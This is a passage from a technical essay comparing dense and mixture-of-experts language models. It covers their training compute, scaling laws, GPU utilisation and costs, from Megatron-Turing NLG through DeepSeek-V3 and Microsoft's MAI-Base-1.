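One larger dense model is available to download, but it received very little training at full size. Tele-FLM-1T, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and China Telecom released in 2024, has 1,084 billion parameters in 140 layers.

Li and colleagues could not afford to train a trillion parameters from the start, so they grew the model in stages:

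| Stage | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 billion | 2,003 billion | 6.4 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 102 billion | 300 billion | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 1,084 billion | 15.7 billion | 1.0 × 10^23 |

At each enlargement, the developers widened the layers and added new ones, made by copying the existing layers that changed their input the least. They first multiplied the output of the new parts by zero, so the larger model initially gave the same predictions as the smaller one. Then they gradually raised the multiplier to one as training continued.

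All three stages together took about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than Megatron-Turing NLG. Training the full-size model on all 2.3 trillion tokens would have taken 16 times as much. The full-size model trained on less than 1% of the text, about one token for every 69 parameters. Li and colleagues report that the loss fell faster after each enlargement. They had no budget to run a full set of tests, or to train a second model from scratch to see whether growing the model in stages had reduced its quality.

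The model page, BAAI & TeleAI's *Tele-FLM-1T*, lists 896 A800s (a version of the A100 for the Chinese market) and a training time of about two months including downtime. The two months probably cover only part of the training, because if they covered all three stages, model utilisation would have been over 60%, well above that of any large run described so far. A single replica of the full-size model filled the whole cluster, with 32 GPUs sharing each layer, so there was no data parallelism. Tele-FLM-1T shows that a dense model of this size can train for thousands of steps on fewer than 1,000 GPUs without diverging, but it is not evidence of how good a properly trained one would be.

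The evidence for other dense models above 540 billion parameters is either rumour or too vague to count. *Compute-intensive models* lists ByteDance's Doubao-pro as a dense model with 500 billion parameters, and its notes mention an 800-billion-parameter version in training in late 2024. The source is a post on a Chinese investors' forum, and Epoch AI marks the entry "speculative", its label for figures that could be off by a factor of 31. ByteDance has not confirmed the larger model, which would be the largest dense model trained in the ordinary way if it was finished. BTW Media reports that China Telecom trained a model with a trillion parameters on tens of thousands of Chinese-made chips. A parameter count alone doesn't show that a model is dense, and most recent models of that size whose design is public are mixtures of experts.

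OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. An article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, repeats a leak on X that puts it at 10 trillion parameters. The same leak gave August as the release month, but the model came out in September. Even if the leaked size is right, the model is probably not dense. Compute-optimal training of a dense model with 10 trillion parameters would take about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, 14 times the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. With the estimated compute, OpenAI could have trained such a model on only about 16 trillion tokens, or 1.6 per parameter, which is close to the ratio for PaLM, a model trained on too little text for its size.

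## DeepSpeed-MoE: the same quality for a fifth of the computation

Each token uses only some of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters, so the model can grow many times larger while the operations per token barely change. In January 2022, Rajbhandari and colleagues called much larger dense models infeasible and reported that a mixture-of-experts model had matched the quality of a dense one with a fifth of the computation.

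### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A mixture-of-experts layer usually changes only the feed-forward part of a transformer layer and leaves attention alone. Instead of one pair of feed-forward matrices it has many pairs, called experts. It also has a small matrix called the router, or gate, with one row for each expert. Each token goes through four steps:

1. The router multiplies its matrix by the token's list of numbers, which gives every expert a score.
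2. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one.
3. The one or few experts with the highest weights process the token, and the others do nothing.
4. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose the token's list is (1, 2) and the router has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The four scores are 1, 2, −1 and 1, and the weights are 0.21, 0.56, 0.03 and 0.21. If each token goes to one expert, expert 2 processes this token, and the layer's output is 0.56 times that expert's output.

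Multiplying by the weight lets the router learn. Training works by small adjustments, and the choice of an expert is all or nothing, so it has no gradient. But the loss depends smoothly on the weight of 0.56. If expert 2's output helps the prediction, training raises that weight, and the router becomes more likely to send similar tokens to expert 2. To keep the router from sending too many tokens to a few experts, developers add a small penalty to the loss for uneven routing, or raise the scores of experts that received too few tokens in the previous step.

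Computation depends on the active parameters, while memory depends on the total. The 1.3-billion-parameter model in Microsoft's experiment has 24 layers and a list length W of 2,048, so each feed-forward part has 8W², or about 34 million, parameters. Rajbhandari and colleagues put 128 experts of that size in every other layer. The experts in those 12 layers hold 51.5 billion parameters, and the rest of the model brings the total to about 52 billion. Each token passes through only one expert in each of those layers, so it uses 1.3 billion parameters, as in the dense version.

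### The experiment

Rajbhandari and colleagues trained dense models with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and versions of the two smaller ones with 128 experts. They trained all five on 300 billion tokens of the text used for Megatron-Turing NLG, using 128 A100s. The 1.3-billion model with experts ended with about the same loss as the dense 6.7-billion model. Training the model with experts took 5.2 times fewer operations (2.3 × 10^21 FLOP against 1.2 × 10^22), though it has nearly eight times as many parameters in total.

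The team also compared accuracy on six tests without solved examples in the prompt:

| Test | Dense, 1.3 billion | Dense, 6.7 billion | 1.3 billion active, 52 billion total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 63.7 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 73.4 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| BoolQ (questions on a passage) | 63.4 | 67.0 | 64.9 |
| RACE-h (school reading test) | 35.6 | 37.4 | 38.1 |
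| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 10.1 | 23.5 | 31.3 |
| WebQs (general knowledge) | 3.3 | 5.1 | 7.2 |

The two models are about equally good on average, but they have different strengths. The mixture-of-experts model was clearly better at recalling facts and worse on LAMBADA and BoolQ, where the answer depends on the passage. The 350-million model with experts differed from the dense 1.3-billion model in the same way. Extra parameters may mostly help a model store facts, though two pairs of models are weak evidence for that.

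The dense model was a reasonable baseline for compute, because by the corrected Chinchilla formula no dense model could have reached its loss with more than about 6% less. Its speed is a more questionable baseline. The 6.7-billion-parameter dense model processed 70 passages per second and the mixture-of-experts model 372, which is 5.3 times as many. If every passage had 2,048 tokens, the full runs would take about 74,000 GPU-hours for the dense model and 14,000 for the mixture-of-experts model. Both would then have run at about 45 useful teraFLOP/s per GPU, which is 15% of peak and half the utilisation of Megatron-Turing NLG. The mixture-of-experts model therefore saved as much time as its lower operation count would predict, but neither model ran efficiently.

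### From 6.7 billion parameters to a trillion

Rajbhandari and colleagues then suggested that, if "the scaling holds", a model as accurate as a trillion-parameter dense one could cost only as much to train as a dense model with 200 billion parameters. The claim depends mostly on that assumption, because the largest dense model they had matched was 150 times smaller than the trillion-parameter one.

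Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, already had 1.6 trillion total parameters, so Smith and colleagues had to call Megatron-Turing NLG the largest "monolithic" transformer, not simply the largest. But most of the evidence that experts save computation came from models that read one text and write another, such as translation systems. Researchers had done less to test whether the saving carried over to models like GPT-3 or lasted as models grew.

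A month later a DeepMind team published evidence that it did not last. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with up to 512 experts per layer and up to 200 billion total parameters. They tried three ways of choosing the expert. One used scores like those described above, with an extra step that balanced the load. Another trained the router by reinforcement learning, and the third ignored the context altogether and took the token's number in the vocabulary, divided it by the number of experts and used the remainder. All three lowered the loss at every size, and the same form of scaling law fitted them all:

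log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

Here N is the number of active parameters and E the number of experts, slightly adjusted for very small and very large values. For the scored method, which is the best, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009. Because c is positive, the benefit of experts shrinks as the model grows. Ten times as many experts lower the loss by 6% with 1 billion active parameters and by 2% with 100 billion. The benefit disappears at 937 billion, and for the other two methods it disappears at about 85 billion.

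This law roughly agrees with Microsoft's experiment but not with the extrapolation. It predicts that a model with 1.3 billion active parameters and 128 experts performs like a dense model with about 4.6 billion, not far from the 6.7 billion that Rajbhandari and colleagues matched. With 200 billion active parameters, it predicts performance like that of a dense model with only about 270 billion, far below a trillion. Clark and colleagues also warned against extrapolating from results at a single size.

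They trained every model on 130 billion tokens, though, and expected the 937-billion limit to rise with more text. A model of that size would get only about one token for every seven active parameters. A shortage of text hurts experts more than ordinary layers, because each token trains only the experts that process it. With 128 experts and each token going to one of them, the average expert trains on less than 1% of the text.

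### Scaling laws with enough text

In their reply, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) used over 100 experiments on 16 billion to 130 billion tokens to fit a law in which the amount of training text could vary. They found that when each kind of model gets the best amount of text for its budget, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones grows with the budget. They lowered the loss further by splitting each expert into several smaller ones and sending each token to correspondingly more of them. This allows more combinations of experts with the same number of active parameters.

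Their fitted curves imply that a dense model needs 20 times the compute to match a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP, and more than 40 times the compute to match one trained with over 10^25 FLOP. The second figure is a very long extrapolation, because their largest mixture-of-experts model had 3.7 billion parameters, of which fewer than 100 million were active, so its training took less than 10^20 FLOP.

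Three studies in 2025 compared the two designs at equal compute, with different details but the same general answer:

- Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted one law to over 280 dense and mixture-of-experts runs with up to 2.7 billion active parameters. More experts always gave a lower loss if the developer also shifted compute from parameters to text. For 10^22 FLOP, the best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and 89 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and 137 billion tokens.
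- At Apple, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found that the loss fell steadily as the inactive share of the model rose, and that this benefit didn't fade at larger budgets.
- At Ant Group, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. The compute advantage over dense models grew with the budget and with the share of inactive experts.

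Tian and colleagues also tested their prediction directly, so their result is the strongest of these. They trained a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and 17.5 billion in total, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model had a slightly lower loss and slightly better test scores, and used a seventh of the compute. It had less than three times as many total parameters as the dense model, whereas Microsoft's needed nearly eight times as many as the dense model it was compared with.

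The factor of seven somewhat overstates the mixture-of-experts model's advantage. The dense model was trained on a trillion tokens, or 164 per parameter, which is far more than the compute-optimal amount. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a dense model with about 14 billion parameters and 290 billion tokens would reach the same loss with a third less compute, which would cut the advantage to about five. The mixture-of-experts model may also have been far from its own best split between parameters and tokens, so the true ratio could be above or below five.

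*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes between changes to a scaling law's constants and changes to its exponents. It is still unclear which of these adding experts improves. Better constants would save the same proportion of compute at any budget, while better exponents would save a larger proportion as budgets grow. Krajewski, Ludziejewski, Tian and their colleagues all report a growing advantage, but the models they trained were far smaller than Megatron-Turing NLG. The evidence supports a saving of about five to seven times at billions of dense-equivalent parameters. The saving probably persists at hundreds of billions, but its size there hasn't been established.

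A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better score on every task either. Abnar and colleagues compared models with the same pre-training loss and found that those with fewer active parameters did worse at reading comprehension. For language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, the loss predicted the score equally well for both kinds of model. They suspect that some tasks need more computation per token. In their tests, writing out the reasoning step by step helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters.

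### Memory

Smith and colleagues counted 20 bytes of memory per parameter for training. At that rate, Microsoft's 52-billion-parameter model needs about a terabyte, compared with 134 gigabytes for the dense model it matched. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated that matching a dense model with 500 billion parameters might take over 5 trillion parameters, which would need more than 5,000 GPUs to hold them. They seem to have had GPUs with 32 gigabytes in mind. At 20 bytes each, 5 trillion parameters would fit on 1,250 of Selene's 80-gigabyte A100s, fewer than the 2,240 that trained Megatron-Turing NLG.

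DeepSpeed-MoE also shrinks the model by putting fewer experts in the earlier layers, where they helped much less than in the later ones. It gives every token one fixed expert in addition to the one the router chooses. These changes cut the total from 52 billion to 31 billion parameters with similar test scores.

All 52 billion parameters also have to stay in memory when the model is in use. Each token uses only 1.3 billion of them, but a batch of many tokens can use nearly all the experts.

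A dense model can be the better choice when memory is limited enough. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for a model that has to run on particular hardware. For a model trained with 10^22 FLOP and run on one 80-gigabyte H100, the best number is 16. With 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than Megatron-Turing NLG took, the best model for one H100 is dense, because that is enough compute to train as many parameters as the GPU can hold. With the same compute and a server with eight H100s, the best number is 16. Under looser memory limits, experts can save memory. Among models with 1.1 billion total parameters and equal training compute, versions with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense one.

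### Routing, traffic and idle GPUs

The router needs little computation until the experts become small and numerous. In an extreme example from Krajewski and colleagues, each token is a list of 256 numbers and each layer has 4,096 small experts. The router in each layer then has about a million parameters, twice as many as the experts that process the token have. In a less extreme model, splitting each expert into 16 parts trained more slowly in real time than splitting it into eight, because the time spent on routing outweighed the gain.

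Traffic between GPUs adds more overhead. Developers usually place different experts on different GPUs, which is called expert parallelism. In every mixture-of-experts layer, each GPU sends the lists of numbers representing its tokens to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts, then receives the results. The backward pass repeats the exchange. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that sending each token to two experts instead of one improved the loss slightly, but doubled the traffic and increased computation by about a third.

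In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) of Amazon measured how these overheads affect which model is best. They fitted a scaling law to about 150 mixture-of-experts runs and combined it with a model of training speed on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. When they counted only operations, the best model was always the one with the largest inactive share they tested. But on 512 GPUs that model took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the one with the smallest inactive share, and the model with the smallest experts took 2.7 times as long as the one with the largest. Both comparisons are between mixture-of-experts models, so neither gives the slowdown relative to a dense model.

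Part of the delay comes from exchanging tokens, which Sarkar and colleagues advise keeping inside one server, as with tensor parallelism. Part comes from the arithmetic, because each expert receives only some of the tokens and GPUs multiply small matrices inefficiently. For a fixed number of GPU-hours, the best models had about 4% to 8% of their parameters active, and adding more inactive parameters raised the predicted loss.

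They checked the approach with four training runs on 64 GPUs, of models with up to 250 billion total parameters. The speed model ranked the four correctly. When they compared losses at the same number of operations, one model with small experts was ahead for much of the training. At the same GPU time, a model that used the GPUs more efficiently overtook it much earlier. The differences at the end of training were small.

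For 256 B200s running for 20 days, Sarkar and colleagues' method picked a model with 14.5 billion active parameters and a predicted utilisation of 12.4%. Meta measured 41% to 43% when it trained the dense Llama 3.1 405B on H100s. If utilisation differed that much between a mixture-of-experts run and its dense equivalent, a sevenfold saving in operations would become only a twofold saving in GPU-hours. The comparison is rough because the GPUs and software differ, and Sarkar and colleagues attribute part of the penalty for small experts to their own software. In Microsoft's experiment, the mixture-of-experts model's utilisation was no lower than the dense model's.

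## DeepSeek-V3 and MAI-Base-1: what three million GPU-hours bought later

DeepSeek-V3 took about as many GPU-hours to pre-train as Megatron-Turing NLG, but it trained on 55 times as much text. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek (2024) reports that pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 GPUs. Megatron-Turing NLG took 2.6 million GPU-hours to train on 270 billion tokens, assuming the run had no problems.

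DeepSeek's count may also assume that nothing went wrong. The company gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to exactly 2.664 million for 14.8 trillion tokens, so it may have calculated the total from the training speed.

Extending the model to longer passages took another 119,000 GPU-hours and post-training 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The figure excludes earlier research and the experiments on designs, methods and data. If those experiments were in the range that Cottier and colleagues found for other models, the compute for the whole project would have cost $7 million to $22 million. The cost of the final run also depends on the assumed rent. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure, but only $2.9 million, which implies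 a rent of little more than $1 an hour.

The most informative comparison is with Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on nearly the same number of tokens (15.6 trillion). *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5 on MMLU, against 87.3 for Llama, and Meta used 11 times as many GPU-hours. Controlled experiments on much smaller models had found that a mixture of experts reduced training compute by a factor of five to seven. The tenfold difference in operations per token isn't a clean measurement of that saving, because the two large models differ in their training text, chips and methods, and Meta's came out five months earlier. But it is good evidence that a mixture of experts still saves compute at this size.

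Meta had chosen a dense design partly for stability. DeepSeek reports that it trained V3 without any unrecoverable loss spikes or returns to an earlier checkpoint.

### MAI-Base-1

Microsoft, which had built Megatron-Turing NLG with NVIDIA, later trained its own mixture-of-experts model, MAI-Base-1. The model has 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the report on a reasoning model developed from it. Microsoft pre-trained MAI-Base-1 on 30 trillion tokens using 8,192 GB200 GPUs, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

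Interruptions and slowdowns added 51 hours to the run. Its goodput, the ideal time divided by the actual time, was 90.0%, so those 51 hours were a tenth of the total, and the run lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks. Ideally it would have taken 459 hours, or 3.76 million GPU-hours, but it used 4.18 million. At $2.74 an hour, the price of an H100 in October 2026, 4.18 million GPU-hours would cost $11 million, though a GB200 presumably costs more.

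The stated utilisation supports this calculation. Training compute is 6 × 34.7 × 10^9 × 30 × 10^12 = 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Over 3.76 million GPU-hours, that is 461 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 18% of the chip's 16-bit peak of 2,500 teraFLOP/s. Microsoft AI reports about 20%, but its count also includes the comparisons between tokens in attention.

MAI-Base-1 was trained on about 865 tokens per active parameter. Microsoft AI puts the compute-optimal range for such models at 100 to 200, but trained on more text to get a compact model that is cheap to run, much as Meta did with its smaller Llamas. More than half the training text was code.

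### Where the gain came from

The number of tokens a GPU gets through in an hour depends on its useful speed and on the operations each token needs:

tokens per GPU-hour = useful FLOP/s × 3600 ÷ (6 × active parameters)

For Megatron-Turing NLG, this is 93 × 10^12 × 3600 ÷ (6 × 530 × 10^9), or about 105,000. The GPU-hours in the table are for training without interruptions:

| | Megatron-Turing NLG | DeepSeek-V3 | MAI-Base-1 |
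|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 530 billion | 671 billion | 962 billion |
| Active parameters | 530 billion | 37 billion | 34.7 billion |
| Tokens | 270 billion | 14.8 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 8.6 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| GPU-hours | 2.6 million | 2.66 million | 3.76 million |
| Useful teraFLOP/s per GPU | 93 | 343 | 461 |
| Tokens per GPU-hour | 105,000 | 5.6 million | 8.0 million |

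DeepSeek-V3 therefore trained on 53 times as many tokens per GPU-hour as Megatron-Turing NLG, and MAI-Base-1 on 76 times as many. Each gain is the product of four factors:

| Factor | DeepSeek-V3 | MAI-Base-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer active parameters | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| Faster chips (16-bit peak) | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, in theory | 2 | 1.5 |
| Share of the resulting peak, relative to Megatron-Turing NLG | 0.58 | 0.41 |
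| All four multiplied | 53 | 76 |

The factor for active parameters is 530 ÷ 37, or about 14, for DeepSeek-V3 and 530 ÷ 34.7, or about 15, for MAI-Base-1. It is the largest factor for both models, but it overstates the gain from experts alone, because Megatron-Turing NLG was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Smith and colleagues could have achieved part of that gain with a smaller dense model.

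The chip factor compares peak speeds with the A100's 312 teraFLOP/s. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market that, according to Zhao and colleagues, has slower links between GPUs and slower 64-bit arithmetic. Its 16-bit peak should therefore match the H100's 989 teraFLOP/s, 3.2 times the A100's. The H800's assumed rent of $2 an hour is only 17% above the $1.71 that the estimate for BLOOM implies for an A100, so nearly all the gain in speed also reduced the cost in dollars.

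Megatron-Turing NLG's GPUs did most of their arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. A GPU can in theory multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast. For most of the model, DeepSeek did all three multiplications per matrix (one forward, two backward) in 8 bits, for a theoretical speedup of 2. Microsoft AI used 8 bits for the forward pass and for the gradients passed down to the layer below, but kept 16 bits for the gradients of the parameters. Two of the three multiplications then take half as long, so all three together take two-thirds as long, a theoretical speedup of 1.5.

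Rounding to 8 bits can harm training. DeepSeek found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which could make a sum of 4,096 products almost 2% wrong. Its engineers moved the running sum to 32-bit registers every 128 products. They also scaled the numbers in small groups, so that one unusually large value did not ruin the precision of the rest. In test runs on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit arithmetic.

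The last factor, the speed-up from 8-bit arithmetic, is the least certain. Some operations, such as those in attention, stayed at 16 bits or more, so the real speed-up was below the theoretical one and the GPUs came somewhat closer to their true peak than the table shows. Utilisation against the 16-bit peak alone was 30% for Megatron-Turing NLG, 35% for DeepSeek-V3 and 18% for MAI-Base-1. Meta measured 41% to 43% for its dense model on H100s with 16-bit arithmetic. So DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic roughly offset the overhead of its mixture-of-experts design and the slower links.

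On DeepSeek's GPUs, running at the same useful speed, training Megatron-Turing NLG would have taken 0.7 million GPU-hours, or two weeks on 2,048 GPUs, and cost $1.4 million in rent. But training a dense model of the same size, 530 billion parameters, on DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens would have taken 38 million GPU-hours, or more than two years on the same cluster.

### Traffic between the experts

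Each token in DeepSeek-V3 goes to 8 of 256 experts in a layer, plus one that every token uses. Each layer's experts were spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so most tokens had to cross the network. DeepSeek found that this traffic took about as long as the computation, so the GPUs would have been idle about half the time if they had waited for it.

DeepSeek hid most of the delay by having each GPU compute on one micro-batch while the tokens of another were in transit. Micro-batches also entered the 16-stage pipeline from both ends, which reduced the time GPUs sat idle. The router could choose experts on at most four servers for each token, and the GPU sent the token's numbers only once to each server, where the faster internal links passed them on. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism because the H800's links inside a server carry 400 gigabytes per second, compared with the H100's 900.

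Microsoft AI had better hardware for expert traffic. In a GB200 rack, fast links connect 72 GPUs, compared with eight in an ordinary server. The team used 64 GPUs per rack, kept the others as spares, and put eight of each layer's 512 experts on each GPU. All expert traffic therefore stayed inside the rack, and only the exchange of gradients and parameters between racks, once per step, crossed the slower network. The GPUs also compressed each token's vector from 6,656 numbers to 3,072 before sending it to the experts.

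Even so, Microsoft AI struggled to keep utilisation high. Utilisation fell from 22% to 16% when the company went from 192 experts per layer to 512 smaller ones and doubled the number of GPUs, and the engineers needed a series of software changes to get it back to 20%. They also accepted some loss of speed so that two identical runs would produce bit-for-bit identical models, which makes faults easier to find.

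MAI-Base-1 alternates layers that contain experts with layers that contain a small dense feed-forward network. Microsoft AI compared this with two designs that had experts in every layer. To reach the same loss, the alternating design needed about as many operations (6% fewer to 3% more) but 18% to 27% less time. This agrees with Sarkar and colleagues' measurements.

NVIDIA's engineers have since reduced these delays further. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a refinement of ZeRO-3 that schedules the collection of parameters for each matrix separately instead of for a whole layer, so a multiplication doesn't wait for parameters it won't use. On 12,288 GB300 GPUs, which are improved Blackwells, a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters ran at 13.0 exaFLOP/s (13.0 × 10^18 operations per second). At that speed, the operations used to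 train Megatron-Turing NLG would take about 18 hours.

DeepSeek-V3 has become a standard test of training speed. NVIDIA reports 1,648 teraFLOP/s per GPU on 256 GB300s, nearly five times the useful speed in DeepSeek's run. Its earlier results on GB200s were 606 teraFLOP/s per GPU. At 250 billion operations per token, repeating DeepSeek's pre-training at the GB300 speed would take about 0.6 million GPU-hours. This estimate uses a benchmark speed, which leaves out failures, and it relies on figures from the company that sells the hardware.

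### How far the design has spread

NVIDIA wrote in July 2026 that frontier pre-training "has converged on mixture of experts". Among large models with published designs, the evidence supports this:

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
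| MAI-Base-1 | Microsoft | 962 billion | 34.7 billion | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% |

The sizes of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from a comparison by Microsoft AI, and the size of Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba released in August 2026, comes from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL72* lists Muse Spark Open, which Meta launched that October. Meta's move to a mixture-of-experts model is notable because it had built the largest dense model trained at full scale in 2024.

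Qwen3.8-Max has 4.5 times as many parameters as Megatron-Turing NLG, which is within the range of three to five times that Rajbhandari and colleagues had called infeasible for a dense model. But it uses less than a fifth as many parameters to process each token as Megatron-Turing NLG does.

In the NVIDIA blog post *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models*, Koparkar goes further and says that virtually every frontier model has this design. The claim is easy to check for open models, and Koparkar notes that the ten most intelligent all use a mixture of experts. Outsiders cannot confirm it for OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models because the companies do not publish their architectures.

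### Small dense models

Most dense models still being released have a few tens of billions of parameters. Google's Gemma 4 31B appears to be dense, since Microsoft AI lists one size for it and two for nearly every other model in its comparison. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter model alongside Qwen3.8-Max, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. It is probably dense too, because its name, Qwen3.8-27B, gives only one parameter count, while the larger model's full name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, also gives the number of active parameters.

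The main reason to build a dense model at this size is memory. At 2 bytes per parameter, 27 billion parameters take 54 gigabytes and fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU, while Qwen3.8-Max's 2.4 trillion parameters take 4.8 terabytes and need 60 such GPUs. This is consistent with Ludziejewski and colleagues' calculation for a single H100.

Zhao and colleagues argue that mixture-of-experts models also suit personal computers, because a modest processor can run a model with few active parameters quickly. They report nearly 20 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters out of 236 billion, and fewer than 10 for dense models with 70 billion parameters on similar hardware. But the computer must hold all 236 billion parameters in memory, which takes 118 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, so a dense model is the better choice when memory is short. Some developers still use experts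 in small models. NVIDIA reports that the June 2026 round of MLPerf Training added pre-training tests for both DeepSeek-V3 and the far smaller GPT-OSS-20B, which is also a mixture of experts.

A dense model needs less memory but loses some quality. Microsoft AI compared the dense Gemma 4 31B with MAI-Base-1, which has a similar number of active parameters, on text that neither had trained on. Gemma's loss per byte was 5% higher on questions and answers, 6% higher on code and about 10% higher on science and mathematics. MAI-Base-1 trained mostly on code, science and mathematics, which may account for part of the gap.

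## What the runs have in common and where they differ

Chip-hours from 2018 and 2026 are hard to compare because a GB200 does far more work in an hour than the TPUs that trained BERT. Dollar figures from different years are also hard to compare. The last column of the table below therefore gives the cost of every run as if its developer had rented H100s in October 2026, using Epoch AI's method for converting operations into dollars. At a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, a price of $2.74 an hour and 35% utilisation (the average over Meta's whole Llama 3.1 405B run), 10^24 FLOP costs $2.2 million. The chip-hours are for the chips each developer actually used.

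| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost on rented H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large (2018) | 340 million | 340 million | up to 128 billion | up to 380 | up to 2.6 × 10^20 | 6,100 (TPU) | under $600 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.14 × 10^23 | about 2.5 million (V100) | $0.7 million |
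| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | 530 billion | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 | at least 2.6 million (A100) | $1.9 million |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | not published | $1.3 million |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.53 × 10^24 | 4.4 to 5.9 million (TPU v4) | $5.6 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30.8 million (H100) | $84 million |
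| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.7 million (H800) | $7.3 million |
| MAI-Base-1 (2026) | 962 billion | 34.7 billion | 30 trillion | 865 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 4.2 million (GB200) | $14 million |

The dollar column gives the cost of repeating each run, which for the older models is well below what their developers spent. Epoch AI's amortised estimates for the original runs are $2 million for GPT-3 and $4 million for Megatron-Turing NLG, two to three times the rental costs in the table. The table's figure for Llama is probably too high. Mezha's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* reports that Grok 4 cost nine times Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 3, which puts Llama at about $54 million. The gap between that estimate and the table's figure is normal for amortised and rental costs.

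The table also covers only pre-training. Microsoft then trained MAI-Base-1 on another 3.55 trillion tokens, mostly in longer passages, which added about 12% to the model's training operations.

### From parameters to tokens

Training compute grew about 3,300-fold from BERT-Large to Megatron-Turing NLG, because the number of parameters grew 1,560-fold and the number of training tokens about 2-fold. From Megatron-Turing NLG to Llama 3.1 405B, compute grew 44-fold, entirely because the number of training tokens grew 58-fold. The number of parameters fell by a quarter.

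Labs prioritised parameters over training text most strongly in 2020 and 2021. Google had trained T5-11B on a trillion tokens in 2019, more than three times as many as were used for GPT-3 or Megatron-Turing NLG. Text per run fell for two years after OpenAI published a scaling law that favoured larger models, and rose again after Chinchilla.

The number of active parameters has stopped growing among models whose design is public. The highest count for a fully trained model is still PaLM's 540 billion, from 2022, and the large mixture-of-experts models released since have between 32 billion and 95 billion active parameters. The highest estimate of training compute, however, rose 45-fold, from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 to GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 in 2026.

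These two trends come from different models, though. The largest estimates are for models from OpenAI and xAI, which have not published the models' sizes, and the two mixture-of-experts runs in the table used less than a fifth of Llama's compute. The amount of text doesn't explain the rise either. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) puts GPT-4's training text at almost 13 trillion tokens, a figure that OpenAI has not confirmed. Three years later, Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Base-1 on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed text written by people, which is only 2.3 times as much if the GPT-4 figure is right.

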